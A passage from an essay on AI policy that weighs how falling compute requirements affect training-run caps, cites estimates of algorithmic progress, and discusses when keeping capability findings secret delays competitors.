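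The argument also doesn't cover methods whose gain stays constant. A change worth 1.05× at every scale doesn't become easier to notice as compute budgets rise. It may stay undiscovered for years, but withholding it delays capabilities very little because the gain is small. Secrecy could matter when the gain is large and few people would think to look for it.

### What this means for compute caps

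Forethought also concludes that limits on the largest training runs work better than older estimates implied. It discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and this assumption helps justify restricting research as well.

But some of that fall happened only because budgets grew. Forethought compares the usual halving time of about 8 months with one of about 13 months when compute stays at 10¹⁸ operations. If a capability takes 10²⁶ operations today, 100 times the proposed cap, developers could reach it under the cap after about four and a half years with the 8-month halving time, or about seven years with the 13-month one.

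The 13-month figure is a weak basis for policy. It depends on the first version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues, and almost all of the progress behind it comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, which developers have already made. Forethought points out that the halving time would be much longer without that switch. On the other hand, a cap of 10²⁴ allows gains that would never appear at 10¹⁸.

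*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a much wider range of 3× to 60× a year. At 60×, the same capability would fit under the cap in just over a year. The paper concludes that regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and that dangerous training could eventually move to small clusters that nobody monitors. If one consumer chip were enough for such training, rules based on compute would probably stop working.

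The 60× figure is probably too fast for a world with an effective cap, because it measures the progress of developers who are catching up, and under a cap they would have fewer stronger models to learn from.

Capabilities can still improve quickly when compute grows slowly. Epoch AI wrote in its newsletter that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. Under a cap on training runs, developers could still improve their data and run many small experiments. It seems reasonable to expect a cap to last longer than a 3× rate implies for pretraining methods, but this is much less certain for data and post-training.

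### Rare skill and secrecy

Some findings may depend more on a person with unusual ability than on compute. *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* cites Claude Shannon's information theory, for which the closest earlier work was 20 years old and nobody had come much nearer since. A finding like that could have a T of decades, in which case withholding it would matter a great deal.

Such cases are hard to verify, because once a result is public, other researchers who were close to it stop working on it. One commenter points out that Shannon's field may have been ready for the idea, with competitors who never got the chance to publish. A researcher judging their own finding has even less evidence and is likely to overestimate how original it is.

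Secrecy makes both T and s hard to estimate, because outsiders can't tell a developer that has secretly found the method from one that has never thought of it. If a large developer already uses the method, publishing it helps only that developer's competitors, so the share of compute that starts using it after publication could be much smaller than the total share that uses it.

Secrecy can also lengthen T. During the First World War, the share of scientists' citations that went to work from the opposing side fell by 85 percent from its prewar level, and the two sides' papers became less similar in subject, according to a study described in New Things Under the Sun. If AI developers stop sharing methods, they may likewise explore different ideas instead of repeating one another's discoveries. A leaked finding could then be new to all the other developers, and its T would be longer than published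 research suggests.
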